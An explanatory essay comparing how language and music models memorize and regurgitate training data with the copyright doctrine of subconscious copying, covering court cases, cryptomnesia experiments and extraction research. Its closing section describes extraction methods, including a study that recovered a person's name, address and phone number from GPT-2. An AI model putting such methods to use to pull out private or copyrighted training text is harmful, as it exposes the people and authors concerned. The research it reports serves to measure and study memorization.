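# Memorization, generalization and the law of subconscious copying in language and music models

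## What counts as copying in law and in machine learning

In machine learning, memorization means that a trained model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, which determine the model's output) encode a particular piece of training data closely enough that someone could extract it. Copyright lawyers have long dealt with a human counterpart, in which a songwriter hears a tune, forgets hearing it, and years later writes it down as new. Disputes in both fields tend to start from two nearly identical passages and turn on whether the later one came from the earlier one or arose independently.

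On 27 December 2023 the New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI. Its complaint set text from GPT-4 beside a Times article on taxi medallions, the permits that New York cabs need. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025) reprints the two texts, which match for paragraphs on end, too closely for chance. Where the newspaper has "its signature yellow cabs", GPT-4 has "its yellow cabs", and the agency that "oversees cabs" becomes one that "oversees medallions". GPT-4 also drops a paragraph about the more than $855 million that the city made from medallions. OpenAI replied publicly that the Times had either told the model to regurgitate or picked its examples out of many attempts.

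In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court imagined a case at the other extreme, in which two poets who know nothing of each other write the same poem. Both poems are original, and each poet can hold a copyright. The poems match even more closely than the taxi articles do, but neither poet copied the other. Usually, neither a judge nor a researcher can directly observe how a text was produced.

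### The steps of a copyright claim

Under *Feist*, a plaintiff must prove ownership of a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit separated the second requirement into two questions while deciding whether "Stairway to Heaven" infringed "Taurus", an earlier composition by Randy Wolfe. The first, copying in fact, is whether the later work derived from the earlier one at all. The second is whether the defendant took enough protected expression, meaning the original wording, melody or arrangement that copyright covers, to make the works substantially similar. Lawyers often use "substantial similarity" for both questions, which the court criticized.

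Plaintiffs seldom have a witness to the copying, so they rely on circumstantial evidence. They show that the defendant had access to the earlier work, meaning a reasonable opportunity to see or hear it, and point to similarities that coincidence or a shared older source would not explain. Similarities in unprotected material also count as evidence of copying. Rural, a Kansas telephone company, had planted fictitious listings in its directory to catch copiers. Feist's rival directory reproduced four of them, along with 1,305 genuine listings. This proved copying, but Rural still lost because names, towns and telephone numbers are facts and it had listed them in the usual alphabetical order.

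The claim against Led Zeppelin failed for a different reason. Jimmy Page admitted in court that he owned the album with "Taurus" on it but denied knowing the song. The jury found that Page and Robert Plant had access to the composition before they created "Stairway", but rejected the claim because the original elements of "Taurus" were not similar to the later song.

An author who never drew on the earlier work has a complete defence, however close the match. This defence protects the two poets, and the Ninth Circuit gives it as the reason the plaintiff must prove copying. English and German courts also require the later work to derive from the earlier one. Forgetting the earlier work is no defence, though. US law does not require intent to copy, and in 1976 a judge held George Harrison liable for a melody he had reproduced subconsciously. Good faith can lower statutory damages but does not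 excuse the infringement.

Authors may use much of what they find useful in other people's works. The US Copyright Act excludes ideas, systems, concepts, principles and discoveries from protection, and courts apply the same rule to facts and, broadly, to styles. In a case about President Ford's autobiography, the Supreme Court said that other writers could repeat the book's historical facts but not Ford's own descriptions of public figures. Similarly, a novelist can write short, flat sentences about fishing, as Hemingway did, without infringing his copyright.

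Music is more complicated because a single track usually carries two copyrights, one in the composition (the melody, harmony and any lyrics) and one in the sound recording, which is a particular captured performance. US federal statute has covered compositions since 1831, but it reached sound recordings only in 1972, and then only new ones. In *Skidmore*, Wolfe's copyright covered only the one page of sheet music deposited at the Copyright Office, so the trial judge would not let jurors compare recordings of "Taurus" with "Stairway". US law also lets anyone imitate the sound of a recording if they perform it afresh and have permission to use the composition. A music model that puts a famous melody in a new voice therefore threatens only the composition copyright, while one that reproduces the recorded sound can threaten both.

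A developer may make copies when it collects training data, and a model may produce more when it generates output. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann trace the copyright questions at each stage in *Talkin’ ’Bout AI Generation*. Two exceptions come up often. Fair use is a US defence that excuses some unlicensed copying after a court weighs four factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original. The European text-and-data-mining exception lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for automated analysis, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use.

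As of 5 November 2026, US courts had not settled how fair use applies to AI training, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). The first appellate ruling came in September, when the Third Circuit upheld Thomson Reuters' win over Ross Intelligence, a startup that had used material derived from Westlaw's headnotes to build a legal search tool (Law360, *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). The judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI.

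### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. In training, a program feeds the model text, and the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. The procedure doesn't instruct the model to store documents, but it doesn't prevent that either.

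To generate text, software runs the trained model on a prompt to get a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. Cooper and Grimmelmann illustrate this with the words "once upon a". If the training data is full of fairy tales, "time" might get a probability of 95%, with a little left over for "midnight", because Poe's "The Raven" opens that way. Software that always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) will write "time" on every run. If it instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, it will occasionally write "midnight", and a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more or less common.

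The chance of getting a whole passage is the product of the chances of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it. For a passage of ℓ tokens *y* after a prompt *p*:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_\ell \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} P(y_t \mid p, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The probability that a model generates a passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each token, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If a model gave every token in a 50-token passage a 50% chance, it would produce the passage about once in a quadrillion attempts. At 95% per token, it would do so about once in 13. A long exact match therefore suggests that the model gave almost every token a probability close to 100%.

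A model can assign a sentence high probability without having memorized it, because some sentences are easy to predict. To tell the two cases apart, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, also measure the probabilities the model assigns to comparable text it cannot have seen, a comparison called a negative control.

Some music models work the same way, with tokens that stand for short slices of encoded sound. Others are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text description, to produce a recording.

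### Memorization, extraction, regurgitation and generalization

People use these four words loosely, and a good deal of the legal argument about AI turns on the differences.

Memorization is a property of the model that exists from training onwards, whether or not anyone ever prompts the model to reproduce what it memorized. Cooper and Grimmelmann offer Google Books as an imperfect analogy. Google stores complete scans of the books, including the one page in ten that it never shows to searchers, who see only snippets. But a database keeps each scan in its own place, while a model spreads what it has learned across overlapping parameters, with no index. Models also memorize selectively. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that a model may have memorized parts of one plaintiff's book and nothing of another's.

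Extraction means obtaining a verbatim or near-verbatim piece of training data from a model's output, and it is the usual evidence of memorization. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) describes how researchers extracted *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* as one continuous, near-verbatim text of more than 300 pages from Llama 3.1 70B, whose parameters anyone can download.

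A model's output counts as memorization only if the model supplies something that the prompt did not. A chatbot given the first line of *Harry Potter* and told to repeat it will do so, and it will do the same with a sentence somebody wrote that morning. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues asked a model to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 it had not seen, and it reproduced both sets at equal rates.

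The economist Tyler Cowen took the worry about prompts to an extreme. He wrote that if you measured a toothpick precisely enough and converted the number into English, you could find today's New York Times in it, and he asked why no one sues the toothpick company. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that this procedure can find any text in the toothpick because the instructions for reading it contain the text. Nobody can extract just any text from a language model. GPT-4 continued the taxi article with sentences that were in the newspaper but not in the prompt, so they must have come from the model. This seems right, though it leaves open how much a long or carefully chosen prompt contributes in any given case.

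A model regurgitates when it reproduces memorized material in its output, whether or not anyone was trying to obtain it. For example, a chatbot asked for a new limerick may return a published one. This is the closest that models come to subconscious copying. Regurgitation isn't always unlawful. ChatGPT has regurgitated an alphabetical list of the fifty US states, which nobody owns.

Generalization means producing suitable new output from patterns learned across many examples. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of pictures a user made with OpenAI's DALL·E 3, showing Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford, England. No such scene exists in *Star Wars*, so the model had no original to reproduce. It combined what it had learned about Vader and about bicycle accidents. The owner of *Star Wars* might still have a claim, because the character is recognizable and copyright can protect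 characters. So an output can infringe without being memorized, just as a model can memorize the list of states without infringing.

### Which parts of the test can become measurements

By May 2026 there were roughly 100 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States, according to Authors Alliance's *On Memorization*, and memorization is already prominent in several. Judges in these cases will hear numbers from machine-learning experts. Which parts of the legal test can researchers measure?

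Access looks like the easiest element to assess, at least where a developer opens its training data to inspection. A search will show whether the work is there, which is much better evidence of access than an album in Jimmy Page's collection. Copying in fact has a fairly natural counterpart in extraction probability, the chance that a model outputs a particular passage given a stated prompt and sampling method, provided there is a negative control for comparison.

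Researchers may be better placed than courts to test for independent creation. A court cannot find out whether George Harrison would have written the same song without hearing the earlier one, but a developer can, in principle, train a second model without the disputed work and see whether it still produces the passage. The difference between the two models on that passage is called counterfactual memorization. Training a large model twice is extremely expensive, which limits the use of this test in practice.

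Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, before claiming extraction, to rule out coincidence. Courts don't use a minimum length to decide whether expression is protected. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite one court that found "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug enough to infringe, and another that refused protection to "most personal sort of deodorant". No minimum word count could produce both results, because the protected phrase is the shorter one. Fair use is even harder to compute, since it depends on what people do with the output and how that affects the market. Intent doesn't need to be measured, because a US plaintiff doesn't have to prove it and a model can regurgitate a passage without anyone having meant it to.

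## Subconscious copying: the cases, the psychology and the critics

The rule that forgetting is no defence goes back to a dispute over an eight-note accompaniment. "Dardanella", a hit of the early 1920s by Felix Bernard and Johnny Black, has an ostinato, a figure that repeats beneath the melody. Shortly after the song faded from popularity, Jerome Kern used the same figure in the same way under the refrain of "Ka-lu-a". Fred Fisher, who owned the copyright in "Dardanella", sued, and in 1924 the case came before Learned Hand, then a federal trial judge in New York.

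Kern swore that he had been unaware of any plagiarism. Hand gave him the benefit of the doubt, partly because Kern had so little reason to steal. He was already an established composer, a borrowed bass line would earn him next to nothing, and producers might avoid him if a court caught him stealing. But Hand also rejected coincidence as an explanation, because the two figures were identical, Kern had certainly heard "Dardanella" often, and the defendants could find no similar figure in earlier popular music. "Everything registers somewhere in our memories", Hand wrote, and he concluded that Kern had probably followed the older song without knowing it.

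Hand called the legal point new but plain. A copyright is a right to stop other people from copying, and a composer who uses a protected song as his source has copied it even if he doesn't realize it. It was no excuse that "his memory has played him a trick". Good faith might have protected Kern from a criminal charge, because the crime of infringement required willfulness. But Fisher was suing for a tort, a civil wrong, and Hand observed that liability in tort seldom depends on intent. He awarded $250, the least the statute allowed, and refused to make Kern's side pay Fisher's legal fees. In a commentary on the case, Charles Cronin summarizes the finding as infringement that was most likely unconscious and did Fisher no material damage.

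Another part of the opinion is hard to reconcile with Hand's disbelief in coincidence. The defendants had found nearly the same figure in an old arrangement of Weber's "Mermaid Song" by a composer named Landon. Hand ruled that this did not spoil the copyright in "Dardanella", because nothing suggested that Bernard had taken his figure from Landon. By Hand's own findings, then, two composers had independently written substantially the same accompaniment, yet he could not see how Kern might have been a third. The main difference between Kern and Bernard was that Kern had certainly heard the earlier piece, "Dardanella".

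### George Harrison and "He's So Fine"

"He's So Fine", written by Ronald Mack and recorded by the Chiffons in 1962, spent five weeks at number 1 on the US Billboard chart. It was also one of the top hits in England for seven weeks in 1963, and on 1 June it was number 12 there while a Beatles song was number 1. George Harrison first recorded "My Sweet Lord" in 1970, and Bright Tunes, the company that owned Mack's copyright, sued him the following February.

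The lawyers argued about the charts before they turned to the music. Bellido (2023) examined the trial transcript in *Pop and the Musical Unconscious* and found that Harrison's attorney objected to chart listings as hearsay. The plaintiff responded by subpoenaing a Billboard employee to testify. One expert witness said of a song with that much airplay that "you can't escape it". In Bellido's account, Harrison denied having heard the Chiffons' record, and opposing counsel then made him read aloud from a chart that listed it alongside the Beatles' own. The appeal judges, however, wrote that he had admitted remembering the song from the early sixties. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though nobody disputed that the song had been widely played.

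According to the trial judge in *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (Owen, 1976), "My Sweet Lord" began backstage in Copenhagen, when Harrison slipped away from a press conference, went upstairs and strummed back and forth between two chords while singing "Hallelujah" and "Hare Krishna". Others in the group joined in with harmonies. About a week later they went to a London studio to make an album with the gospel singer Billy Preston. Harrison gave Preston the basic idea and supervised from the recording booth without playing. The melody took its final shape during those sessions, but Harrison could not say exactly when, or who had suggested what.

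The finished song uses two short phrases, which the judge called motif A (sol-mi-re) and motif B (sol-la-do-la-do). Both phrases were common. "He's So Fine" has four As followed by four Bs, and "My Sweet Lord" has four As, three Bs and a transitional passage about as long as the missing B. All the experts agreed that this pattern was highly unusual, and Harold Barlow, one of Harrison's own experts, admitted that he had never come across it anywhere else in his long career. Both songs also have a grace note, a brief ornamental note, in the second B. This is the best evidence in the case, because a composer who likes the overall pattern has no particular reason to put the same ornament in the same place.

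Judge Owen did not think Harrison had copied on purpose. After questioning him over some forty pages of transcript, Owen concluded that Harrison had tried various combinations until one pleased him, and that it pleased him because "his subconscious knew it already had worked" in a song he did not consciously remember. Owen still held that this was infringement.

The subconscious memory behind the song may have been Preston's rather than Harrison's. Harrison testified that Preston might have supplied the grace note, and the judge acknowledged that Preston might have composed motif B as well. The judge still treated Harrison as the composer, and said Preston's part in it made no legal difference because Preston must have known "He's So Fine" too. That reasoning is fair enough for deciding liability, but the judge's account of what happened in Harrison's mind is mostly conjecture. Harrison later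 left the grace note out when he recorded the song himself.

In *ABKCO Music Inc. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd*, Pierce (1983), writing for the Second Circuit, rejected the argument by Harrison's lawyers that his case was unlike Kern's because six years had passed since he heard the song. The lawyers cited *Darrell v. Joe Morris Music Co.* (1940), in which the same court had excused a near-identical tune written about seven and a half years after the alleged exposure. But the Darrell songs shared trite themes, the earlier one had received hardly any publicity, and the court believed the composer who denied ever hearing it. By contrast, Harrison's pattern was rare and the Chiffons' song was a hit.

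The lawyers also argued that the rule would make copyright too much like patent law, under which an inventor can infringe a patent without having seen it. Pierce saw no conflict, because composers who work independently still do not infringe. He added that owners would struggle to enforce their rights if innocent intent excused copying, because intent is hard to prove. Judge Owen had already set the damages at $1,599,987. Bellido reports that Owen said he would have awarded all of the song's earnings if the copying had been deliberate.

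### Michael Bolton and a record that barely charted

In *Three Boys v. Bolton* the exposure was much older and much less certain. The Isley Brothers recorded "Love Is a Wonderful Thing" in 1964. Their label released it in 1966, only as a single, and it reached number 110 on a Billboard list of songs "bubbling under" the Hot 100. In 1990 Michael Bolton and Andrew Goldmark wrote a song with the same title. A jury found that they had infringed, and the judgment came to about $5.4 million.

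Nelson (2000), in *Three Boys Music Corporation v. Michael Bolton*, set out the evidence for the Ninth Circuit. In 1966 Bolton was 13 and Goldmark 15, and both lived in Connecticut and listened to rhythm and blues. Three disc jockeys testified that they had played the record on radio or television, though mostly in other states. Bolton had sung in a band that covered songs by Black singers, and his brother owned a good record collection. When Bolton met Ronald Isley at a benefit concert in 1988, he told him that he had all of Isley's stuff.

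The defence also had strong evidence. Three rhythm-and-blues experts, including the Motown songwriter Lamont Dozier, had never heard of the Isleys' song. Bolton produced copies of *TV Guide* from 1966 suggesting that the television shows in question had not aired in Connecticut. The Copyright Office had registered 129 songs with the Isleys' title, 85 of them from before 1964.

Bolton also played the jury a work tape of the writing session to prove that he and Goldmark had created the song themselves. On the tape, he asks whether the tune they are working on is Marvin Gaye's "Some Kind of Wonderful". The trial judge thought a reasonable jury could infer that Bolton sensed he was copying someone and had named the wrong singer. But songwriters who aren't copying also ask each other whether a new tune sounds familiar, so the remark is weak evidence either way.

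Nelson described the case for access as weak and said that the appeal court might not have reached the jury's conclusion. The court upheld the verdict because some evidence supported it and because American appeal courts rarely overturn a jury's view of the facts. *Three Boys* is therefore a poor guide to whether Bolton actually remembered the song, but it does establish that a jury may find that a songwriter subconsciously remembered a minor record from twenty-four years earlier.

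### The English cases

English judges accept that a composer can copy without knowing it, but they have been slower to find that anyone did. The leading case is *Francis Day & Hunter Ltd v Bron* (Willmer, Upjohn and Diplock, 1963). The publishers of "In a Little Spanish Town", a 1926 song that had stayed popular, sued over "Why", which Peter de Angelis composed in 1959. The trial judge, Wilberforce, found a "definite" or "considerable" similarity between the first eight bars of the two choruses, and said a reasonably experienced listener might have thought that one had come from the other.

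De Angelis, who was 33 and had played in dance bands in the United States, denied ever consciously hearing the earlier song, though he admitted that he might have heard it when he was younger. Wilberforce believed him and declined to infer that he knew the song well enough to have copied it unconsciously. The Court of Appeal agreed. Both melodies used some of the most common tricks of composition, and no more than five consecutive notes matched. According to commentaries on the case by Sipio, Cason and Müllensiefen, Lord Justice Willmer thought coincidence at least as likely as copying. Lord Justice Upjohn stressed that a judge may infer unconscious copying from the facts, but that no legal presumption requires it.

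Wilberforce had told himself to weigh six things, and English judges still use his list:

- how familiar the composer was with the earlier work
- the character of that work, especially how readily it sticks in the mind
- how similar the two works are, viewed objectively
- how likely it is that coincidence produced the similarity
- what other influences the composer had
- how good the composer's own evidence is about whether the earlier work was in his mind

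Familiarity is harder to prove than access. In *Mitchell v BBC* (2011), which concerned cartoon characters for children's television, the judge accepted that BBC staff could have come across Mitchell's designs. According to a commentary from York University, that possibility and the similarities between the designs were enough to require the BBC to explain how it had created its own. For subconscious copying, the judge wanted proof that the staff had some real familiarity with Mitchell's characters, and they had almost none.

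The court had unusually rich evidence in *Sheeran v Chokri* (Zacaroli, 2022). Sami Chokri and Ross O'Donoghue claimed that Ed Sheeran's "Shape of You" had taken its repeated "Oh I" from the chorus of their song "Oh Why". Both hooks climb the first four notes of the minor pentatonic scale, and the words sound the same when sung. The society that collects performance royalties stopped paying Sheeran and his co-writers, so they asked the High Court to declare that they had not infringed copyright.

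In time-stamped recordings of the writing session on 12 October 2016, Sheeran is singing "heya" to the tune at 11:46, over a marimba riff whose bass line cycles through the same four notes. By 12:29 the word has become "Oh I". Sheeran and a co-writer explained that they had worried "heya" sounded too much like "No Diggity". The same rise and fall recurs throughout the rest of "Shape of You", and Sheeran had used similar patterns in at least five earlier songs. Zacaroli judged the evidence that Sheeran had ever heard "Oh Why" to be no more than speculative, and ruled out both deliberate and subconscious copying.

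Zacaroli also addressed the claim that two songs had only a one-in-a-million chance of sharing this combination of features. He called that no more than a starting point, because people comment on coincidences only when the similarities are marked. He noted elsewhere that musicians upload tens of thousands of songs a day. At 20,000 a day, or 7.3 million a year, a phrase with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any given song would appear about seven times a year.

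### Germany: borrowing or double creation

German law distinguishes unconscious borrowing (*unbewusste Entlehnung*), which is infringement, from double creation (*Doppelschöpfung*), which American lawyers call independent creation. German courts consider double creation of anything really distinctive rare, so they treat a close match as initial evidence of borrowing. The defendant can counter it by showing another realistic explanation.

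A 1970 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, illustrates such an explanation. The dispute concerned a song by Karl Götz and a melody from Wilhelm Kienzl's opera *Der Evangelimann*, which shared a motif that turns on a falling semitone and then leaps up a major sixth. The judges pointed out that Chopin, Schubert and Mozart, in *The Marriage of Figaro*, had used the same motif. According to a commentary in the Music Copyright Infringement Resource, an online archive run by two American law schools, the motif was lodged in Götz's unconscious from those earlier works and he was free to use it.

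Unconscious memory is therefore not enough to prove infringement. Götz may well have been remembering, but what he remembered was free for anyone to use. A claimant has to show that the composer drew on the claimant's own work, which gets harder as the passage gets shorter. According to Schwannecke, a publisher alleged in a 1988 case before the same court that "Ein bisschen Frieden", Germany's winning Eurovision entry of 1982, had taken roughly two bars for its chorus.

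### The inference, premise by premise

The judges in all these cases had to evaluate much the same argument:

- Exposure: the composer heard the earlier work.
- Distinctive similarity: the later work shares something with it that composers seldom arrive at.
- No better explanation: a common source, an obvious musical choice or the composer's own habits would not account for the match.
- Therefore memory: the composer reproduced the earlier work. If the denial is credible, the composer did so without knowing it.

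A little arithmetic makes it easier to see how the premises interact. Let *h* be the probability that the composer heard the earlier song. Let *m* be the chance that someone who had heard it would unknowingly reproduce the disputed passage in a new song, and let *c* be the chance of writing the passage without drawing on it. Setting deliberate copying aside, the odds of memory against coincidence are roughly

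$$\frac{h \times m}{c}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that *m* is one in 10,000. If the composer certainly heard the song and the passage would arise independently only once in a million songs, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of memory. That is roughly Harrison's situation. If the passage is a cliché that turns up once in every 1,000 songs, the odds are 10 to 1 against memory, which is closer to *Francis Day*. If the passage is rare but the chance that the composer heard the earlier song is only one in 1,000, the odds are again 10 to 1 against, even though the match is as striking as in the first case. Sheeran's case combined a common passage with a low chance that he had heard the earlier song.

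Lawyers bring evidence about *h*, such as charts, disc jockeys and record collections, and musicologists testify about *c*. The experts can disagree badly. Bellido found that in a parallel English suit over "My Sweet Lord", settled in 1977, one side's musicologist called the resemblance "a cast-iron case". The other side's musicologist later wrote to his counterpart that everyone around the courtroom had heard no resemblance at all.

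Nobody in these cases brought evidence about *m*. Hand asserted that everything registers somewhere, and later judges relied on him. How often does someone reproduce something they have heard while sincerely believing it to be new?

### What the experiments found

Psychologists call the phenomenon cryptomnesia, or inadvertent plagiarism. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published the first experiments on it in *Cryptomnesia* (1989). People in groups of four took turns naming members of a category, such as sports or musical instruments. Afterwards each person tried to recall their own answers, and then to come up with others that nobody had mentioned. Participants were told not to repeat other people's answers, but they did so about 3 to 9% of the time, depending on the task. They were most likely to take an answer from whoever had spoken just before them, probably because they had been busy preparing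 their own turn.

The experiment distinguishes two mistakes that are both called plagiarism. People sometimes recalled another person's answer as their own, and they sometimes offered an old answer as a new one. Only the second resembles what the judge thought Harrison had done. A rate like this also needs a baseline, because someone who had not heard the others might still answer "tennis" when asked for a sport. The judges in *Francis Day* were worried about this kind of coincidence.

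Later researchers found the same errors in word puzzles and brainstorming sessions. Richard Marsh, Joshua Landau and Jason Hicks reported in 1997 that people plagiarized less when they had to attend to where their ideas came from. Neil Macrae and colleagues (1999) found that people plagiarized more when they were distracted, and when their partner was of the same sex, perhaps because such a partner was easier to confuse with themselves.

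Timothy Perfect, Louisa Field and Robert Jones (2009) paired each participant with an accomplice posing as an expert in one of two subjects. When participants tried to produce new ideas a day later, they repeated more of the accomplice's suggestions in that subject than in the other. Asking participants to improve on an idea made them more likely to remember it as their own, but not more likely to repeat it as new.

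That result is relevant to music because young musicians listen most closely to the performers they admire, and Bolton said he was a fan of the Isley Brothers. If people repeat more from sources they respect, the plaintiffs were right to bring up his enthusiasm, although the experiment tested memory after a day rather than after decades.

Separate research concerns implicit memory, which affects what people do without their being aware of it. Jaeger (2008) reviewed this research for lawyers in *Does That Sound Familiar?*. In a typical experiment, people read a list of words including "banana" and "monster", and later fill in the gaps in fragments such as "_ o _ s t _ _". They produce words from the list more often than chance predicts, even when they don't recognize those words. In one study, researchers repeatedly played fourteen words to surgical patients under anaesthetic. The patients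 remembered none of them afterwards, but used them more often than chance predicts when completing words. In another, hearing tunes built according to hidden rules influenced which new tunes listeners preferred.

The last of these comes closest to the judge's picture of Harrison trying combinations until one pleased him, but it still differs greatly from the case of "My Sweet Lord". A slight influence from memory is enough to make someone complete a word or prefer a certain kind of tune, whereas Harrison's song matched a long, specific sequence, including an ornament. These studies make forgotten influence plausible, but they don't show that people reproduce whole melodies that way.

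The experiments also provide little evidence about how long the influence lasts. Jaeger concedes that he knows of none showing implicit influence years after exposure. The closest he cites is a report that the word-fragment effect was as strong after a week as after an hour. The cryptomnesia experiments described here covered similarly short intervals. So the laboratory evidence fits Kern best, since he had heard "Dardanella" not long before. Applying it to Harrison's six-year gap requires a good deal of extrapolation, and it offers almost no direct support for subconscious copying after Bolton's twenty-four years. But an experimenter plays a tune once or a few times, while a listener may hear a hit record dozens of times, and most adults can still sing songs from their teens. Subconscious copying therefore remains possible after a long gap, though it is harder to prove.

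We can't estimate a realistic value of *m* from these experiments. But they do support the part of the doctrine that sounds strangest, that an honest person can repeat someone else's idea minutes after hearing it, despite being told not to, and believe it is new. Hand was right to think that he could believe Kern and still rule against him.

### The critics and the replies

Critics began with the problem of proof. A composer can deny copying on purpose, but it is hard to see how anyone could truthfully deny an influence they would not be aware of. The witnesses in the BBC case could not rule out subconscious copying. Mondaq's *Subconscious copying and copyright court gives helpful guidance* calls their position clearly correct, and adds that the judge then had to re-examine the evidence and the designs himself. Bolton recorded his session and played the tape in court, as a careful defendant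 should, but the trial judge found support for the Isleys in it. Walker (2017), in *Ghosts in the Hit Machine*, an article for American intellectual property lawyers, complains that after nearly a century the line between subconscious copying and independent creation remains unclear.

Sheeran rebutted the inference of copying, so the charge that nobody can goes too far. He had recordings of the phrase changing and earlier songs with the same pattern, and his opponent could not show that he had heard "Oh Why". The charge has more force in the United States than in England. Under the rule in *Three Boys*, a plaintiff who shows access and substantial similarity creates a presumption of copying, and the defendant must then prove independent creation. In England, Zacaroli explained, the burden of producing evidence can shift in that way for deliberate copying, but subconscious copying remains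 a question of fact on all the evidence. An English claimant must also establish that the defendant was familiar with the earlier work.

Critics also complain that the rule penalizes people who listen widely. Every record a songwriter owns adds to the songs they could have copied without knowing it, and Bolton's love of 1960s soul became evidence against him. Jaeger argues that after Kern's case a careful composer could check a new tune against recent radio hits, but after Bolton's they would have to check it against songs from decades earlier that never made the top 100. Harrison said he couldn't understand why the courts were not full of such cases, since 99% of popular music is reminiscent of something.

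This is partly right, but wide listening can also help a defendant. A musician who knows a great deal of music could have picked up a common phrase from many other places, and under Wilberforce's list, English judges should consider those other influences. Harrison's lawyers tried a similar argument when they called an ethnomusicologist who specialized in gospel. He presented "My Sweet Lord" as the product of religious chant and improvisation. Bellido thinks that the focus on charts and melodies led the court to neglect this evidence and left only two explanations, coincidence and unconscious copying. That is a fair criticism of the trial, but it doesn't explain the grace note, which a shared gospel tradition would also need to account for.

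Some critics wanted to abolish the doctrine, including Carissa Alden, who published *A Proposal to Replace the Subconscious Copying Doctrine* in 2008. Jaeger proposed a detailed alternative the same year. Courts would presume that all copying is conscious, but a defendant who could show otherwise would escape liability. The defendant would need a full account of how the work came about, corroborated by other people. Harrison, who gave the judge forty pages of testimony and had worked with a studio full of colleagues, might well have won under this rule.

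Jaeger's main argument is economic. He says composers can't avoid copying that they don't know about, so liability for it can't deter them and instead acts as a tax on all new work. In his hypothetical example, one creative work in five involves unconscious copying, one in twenty of those leads to a successful lawsuit, and a lawsuit costs $100,000, so every new work carries a 1% risk and an expected cost of $1,000. He also argues that liability is unfair, because someone who copies unconsciously puts in the same labour as an independent creator and means no harm.

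The claim about deterrence is too strong. The Sheeran trial heard that Sheeran and a co-writer noticed, after writing "Strip That Down", that it resembled Shaggy's "It Wasn't Me". Zacaroli described this as an instance of subconscious copying. A musicologist advised them to change the song or get permission, and they had permission by January 2017, months before the release. So people can catch unconscious copying afterwards, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives them a reason to check for it. The cost of checking falls more heavily on an amateur than on Ed Sheeran, which is probably the best version of Jaeger's worry.

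The research Jaeger cites also weakens the fairness argument. He says that an unconscious copier is like an independent creator and has not really made a copy, but all of that research is evidence that earlier works do cause later ones, even when the person can't tell. An independent creator would have written the song even if the earlier one had never existed. If the judge was right about Harrison, Harrison might not have. That difference is what mattered to Hand, and the research on implicit memory gives more reason to think it is real.

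Jaeger also considers the objection that nearly every defendant might plead unconsciousness, leaving judges to decide who had really forgotten and who was pretending. He replies that defendants would mostly bring the same evidence they already use to prove independent creation, and that few thieves would stage an elaborate fake writing session in advance. He admits that the original author also has a strong moral claim to be paid, and suggests that unconscious copying might instead be a partial defence, so that the author receives some payment.

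Courts can already do a version of this through damages, as Hand did by awarding $250. This helped Kern because the accompaniment had cost the owner of "Dardanella" nothing. It helped Bolton much less, because the jury attributed 28% of his album's profits to the song, and two thirds of the profits from the song's commercial uses to its infringing elements.

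## Measuring what a model can reproduce word for word

In the songwriting cases, nobody could say how often a person who has heard a tune goes on to reproduce it. Researchers can calculate a similar number for a language model from its token probabilities. The two numbers aren't quite the same, because the cases concerned songwriters who were trying to write something new, whereas most extraction tests prompt the model with part of the original. That is closer to playing George Harrison the first line of "He's So Fine" and asking him to sing the next one.

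Since 2020, researchers have revised their definition of extraction several times, usually because the existing definition missed real cases or treated very different cases alike.

### Extractable with some prompt

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, called a string of text extractable if some prompt exists after which it is the model's most probable continuation. Searching every possible continuation is infeasible for long text, so in practice they accepted what the model generated by ordinary methods. They also counted the training documents that contained the string. They were worried about a model giving out a private person's phone number that may appear in only one document, rather than spelling a word like "Mississippi", which appears in a great many.

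Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, tested GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from the web. They generated a large number of outputs, ranked them by how much they looked like memorized text, and examined 1,800 of the likeliest. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that more than 600 were verbatim training data, including one person's name, address and phone number. This showed that GPT-2 had memorized individual documents, although many people at the time assumed that a model trained on so much text would not. The one-third rate doesn't apply to GPT-2's output in general, because the researchers had picked out the most suspicious samples. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, put the amount recovered from GPT-2 at about 0.00001% of its training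 data.

This definition accepts any prompt, even one that contains the text. Carlini and colleagues noticed this problem and used only short prompts. One successful prompt proves that a passage is extractable, but failed prompts can't prove that it isn't, since nobody can try every prompt. The definition also doesn't distinguish a passage that the model produces every time from one that it produces once in a thousand attempts.

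Nasr and colleagues tightened the definition by requiring that the prompt writer have no access to the training data. This describes an outsider trying to extract text from a model, and it stops the tester from taking the prompt from the document being tested.

### Continuing the real text

In the most common test, a researcher takes a 100-token passage from the training data, gives the model the first 50 tokens, and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Researchers usually use greedy decoding, which gives the same output every time, so one attempt is enough. Nasr and colleagues call a passage that the model completes this way "discoverably memorized". The test takes little compute, and companies often report the result when they release a model.

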